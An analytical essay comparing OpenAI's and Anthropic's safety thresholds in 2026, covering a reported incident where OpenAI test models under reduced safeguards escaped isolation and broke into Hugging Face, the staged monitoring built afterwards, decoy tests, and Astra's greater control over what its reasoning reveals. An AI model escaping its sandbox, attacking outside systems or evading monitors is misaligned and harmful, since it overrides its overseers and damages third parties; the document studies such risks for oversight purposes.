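Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened systems have extra defences against intruders. At the Critical level, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

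The rule was fairly clear about the capability but did not specify the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework for not stating what level of assurance safeguards should reach, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

### The intrusion in July

Before OpenAI had to use this rule, an accident showed that its safeguards already hadn't kept up with its models. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls that isolated them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Astra wasn't involved, but Fortune (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased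 model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

OpenAI had rated Sol High, one level below Critical. At the time, the company mainly monitored internal coding agents and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and didn't monitor every test in which a model could use tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

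Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion. If so, the company had good enough safeguards but wasn't using them where it had deliberately made its models most dangerous. The framework required protection against a misaligned High model before "large-scale internal deployment", and a company could easily think a test doesn't count as deployment.

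### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of test results and expert opinion. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and took another 25 days to confirm the level. Pausing before confirmation was a sensible use of a safety margin, because a developer that waits for proof may run a dangerous model without protection in the meantime.

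OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI gives this result little weight because Astra may have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory.

OpenAI's experts therefore asked Astra to attack widely used software through undiscovered flaws. They watched for safety but weren't allowed to give it any ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the browser version they had tested lacked some of the public release's defences, so they had Astra try again on that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

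The main outside evidence comes from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before release. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware (38%), while Sol solved 34 (15%). But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems. OpenAI could have used that point and Irregular's results to make a reasonable case that Astra was still only High, and avoided some delay. It chose Critical instead, using essentially the same definition as in April 2025, which is fairly good evidence that it didn't bend this threshold. The label had real drawbacks for OpenAI, though it may also have advertised how powerful the model is.

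### What OpenAI changed

Some of the changes followed the intrusion and others followed the finding about Astra:

| Area | Change |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Covers all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools and, since 7 August, every use of Astra with tools |
| Security | Encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies of Astra, fewer services shared between projects, and continuous testing of the boundaries between systems |
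| Use by staff | Alignment tests that a model must pass first, then a period of restricted use |
| Use by customers | Advanced cyber work only for a small group of testers at first, then for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue |
| Pace | A two-week pause in some frontier training after the intrusion, and a longer hold on the largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August |

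The monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful programs, which examine the whole sequence of actions. This is a small proportional protocol in itself. Suppose the detectors cost 5% as much computing power as the activity they watch, and a full examination costs as much as the activity. Examining everything would then double the bill. If the detectors pass on 15% of the activity, the total is

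5% + 15% × 100% = 20%

The split is invented, but the 20% total is OpenAI's own rough estimate. Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" is too high, because OpenAI's figure is a share of the computing power used by the models it monitors, not of everything the company runs. If monitored activity used 30% of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add about 6% to the total. The delays may well have been a bigger burden than the monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards but gives no figure.

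OpenAI also wanted evidence that Astra itself would behave better than the models that had attacked Hugging Face. It took the hardest tasks from the test those models had been doing and added decoys, so that a model could go after the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

The perfect score is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that attacked the decoys 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing 100 such tests, and in 10,000 similar tasks it would attack about 300 times. On 9 September, six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the test relates to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability.

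OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because it has more control over what its written reasoning reveals. The company put more resources into monitoring just as one important kind of monitoring became less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute looked into this before the release, but it had limited time and couldn't complete the tests in which Astra acts as an agent.

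### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

OpenAI kept its promise if the duty to halt began when it officially rated Astra Critical. It announced that rating on 1 September and declared in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release, so it never had a model rated Critical without safeguards that it had declared sufficient.

But OpenAI had suspected Astra's abilities since 6 August, weeks before 1 September, and it continued some training and testing of Astra under the stricter controls in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it made the rating official. A strict reader could argue that "halt further development" should have applied to all of this until OpenAI had published a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that it needed some of the work to develop and test the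 safeguards, and that it did pause whatever fell short of its new rules. The text allows both readings, which is a weakness in a rule for such a serious situation.

It is also hard to tell how much effect the threshold had by itself. The two-week pause was a response to the intrusion. According to Axios, OpenAI stressed that its new measures were part of a broader tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the breach. That is plausible, since the company applied its strictest rules to Astra, which hadn't taken part in the intrusion. But if nothing had gone wrong in July, OpenAI might have acted with much less urgency and had fewer controls ready in August.

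OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. On 3 September, before the rewrite was finished, it released Astra, its first Critical model, under the existing rules. On 28 September OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to an update in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*. It said that it had leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement who all reported to its head of safety. The two sides seem to agree that different people now lead different areas, but disagree about whether a team still connects them.

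An outsider can learn a lot from OpenAI's record about what Astra could do and when the company acted, but it is much harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. The published account summarises an internal Safeguards Report and reasonably omits details that could help attackers. OpenAI's leaders used the internal report to make the decision, but even someone who read it would have had no fixed standard to compare the safeguards with, because no Critical standard existed beforehand.

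### Anthropic's moving threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is meant to identify the point at which AI begins to speed up its own improvement dramatically. This is harder to define than breaking into a browser, and Anthropic has changed the definition several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
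| March 2025 | Divided it into two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy and described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one |
| April 2026 | Specified that "progress" means the capabilities of AI, not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | Specified that AI which only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere doesn't count |

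Anthropic was already close to the lower of the two thresholds at the start of 2026. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate entry-level research, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than its previous model. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The current version has no separate threshold for entry-level research, although Anthropic writes that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

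The April change makes a big difference. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, so a year's progress is ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, which is 81-fold (9 × 9).

Now suppose AI tools let researchers make two years of improvements in efficiency in one year, while computing power grows as before. Progress is then

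3 × 9 = 27-fold

A 27-fold gain is only a year and a half of normal progress, because 9^1.5 is 27. To reach 81-fold, researchers would have to make their methods 27 times as efficient in a year, which normally takes three years. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive could think it had crossed the threshold under one reading of the February text, but be well short of it after April.

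The July change deals with the opposite situation. Suppose that good ideas are becoming harder to find, so that progress this year would be only threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress from what it would have been. Anthropic doesn't count this, because progress might only be continuing at its old speed. Under the July text, the rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest long-run rate it has seen without such help.

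That definition captures runaway acceleration well, but it captures dependence on AI less well. A company in this example relies on AI for half of its progress, which would give a model plenty of opportunity to sabotage its research. The policy covers that danger under a different threshold, for AI systems that a company relies on heavily in important work.

### METR's findings and Anthropic's announcement

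On 5 November, METR estimated in its independent assessment of Anthropic's AI research that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. It also reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report and concluded that the company had understated the acceleration in it.

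METR's estimate of a doubling covers only well-specified tasks, so it is narrower than the doubling the threshold describes. These tasks have clear goals and results that are easy to check, and models may improve faster on them than on the vaguer parts of research. The estimate could also be too low for this purpose, because if AI tools were already speeding up research in 2024 and 2025, the increase over a world without them would be more than twofold.

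Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from its current models. The July text allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

Deciding early is prudent, as it was for OpenAI in August, but it is unclear what the decision requires. For instance, Anthropic must arrange an external review only for reports on "highly capable" models, which are those past this threshold. If it made the decision because of models it expects to have later, it could argue that none of its present models is highly capable, and the policy doesn't settle this. The same definition applies to most of Anthropic's promises about competitors, though some of those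 promises also cover models it will have soon.

The safeguards also lag behind the announcement. Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects by April, before it crossed the threshold, but they won't help prevent theft until they produce something the company can install. Anthropic recommends that developers at this level be able to withstand attacks by groups backed by leading states, but its current policy doesn't commit the company to meeting that standard regardless of what competitors do. Its next Risk Report, due by February 2027 under its own schedule, has to discuss whether the company believes it meets the standard.

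Readers of the August Risk Report couldn't have worked out how fast Anthropic was accelerating, because the report made the acceleration seem smaller than it was. METR could tell only because Anthropic let it see internal data, much of which is still not public. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access and letting it publish an unwelcome conclusion. Without METR, the first clear sign for outsiders might have been a sentence in a document for investors.

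A company that crosses Anthropic's threshold would not necessarily cross OpenAI's. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. A developer that had doubled its pace would fall far short of that. OpenAI rated Astra below even High for self-improvement.

### Better understanding or convenience?

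Companies can have an innocent reason to change a threshold as they approach it. They write thresholds for models that don't exist yet, and discover the ambiguities only when they try to apply them. Anthropic says readers pointed out the double meaning that led to the April change, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If a company kept a bad definition, the wrong thing would trigger its safeguards.

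The worrying explanation is that crossing a threshold is burdensome, so a company that gets close looks harder for reasons to move it. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Staff who are about to miss a release date will naturally examine an inconvenient rule more carefully than a convenient one, and most rules have flaws.

The April and July changes both settled an open question in the way that made the threshold harder to cross, which is some evidence of bias. But if an unbiased company were equally likely to settle each question either way, both changes would go in this direction a quarter of the time. Two changes are too few to prove much, though ten in the same direction would be very suspicious.

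A company's later actions are more informative. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its July definition, only four months after writing it and without waiting to observe the acceleration in its current models. If it had mainly wanted to avoid the threshold, it could have replied to METR that well-specified tasks aren't the same as AI capabilities in general. This supports the innocent explanation, but it would be stronger evidence if crossing the threshold still had the same consequences. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors didn't, so by November it could admit to crossing without having to stop. Judging whether a company changed its rules for convenience therefore means checking the consequences as well as the threshold. OpenAI left its Critical definition alone, but decided what that level would require only after it had a model that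 might have reached it.

It also matters whether a company describes its changes accurately. On its website, Anthropic presented the April update as a clarification that didn't significantly change the substance, but in the changelog at the end of the policy it wrote that the new definition "involves some substantive changes". The difference is small and Anthropic published both descriptions, but someone who read only the website would have had less reason to compare the old and new policies.

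The most direct test would be to apply the old and new definitions to the same evidence. In July, Anthropic could have published whether its models crossed the threshold under the February definition and under the new one. If the answers were the same, the change made no difference to any safeguard, and suspicion would be hard to justify. If the models crossed only the old threshold, the company would have to explain why it was right to exempt them from the safeguards tied to it. METR or another reviewer with access to the internal data could check both answers, ideally before the new definition took effect.
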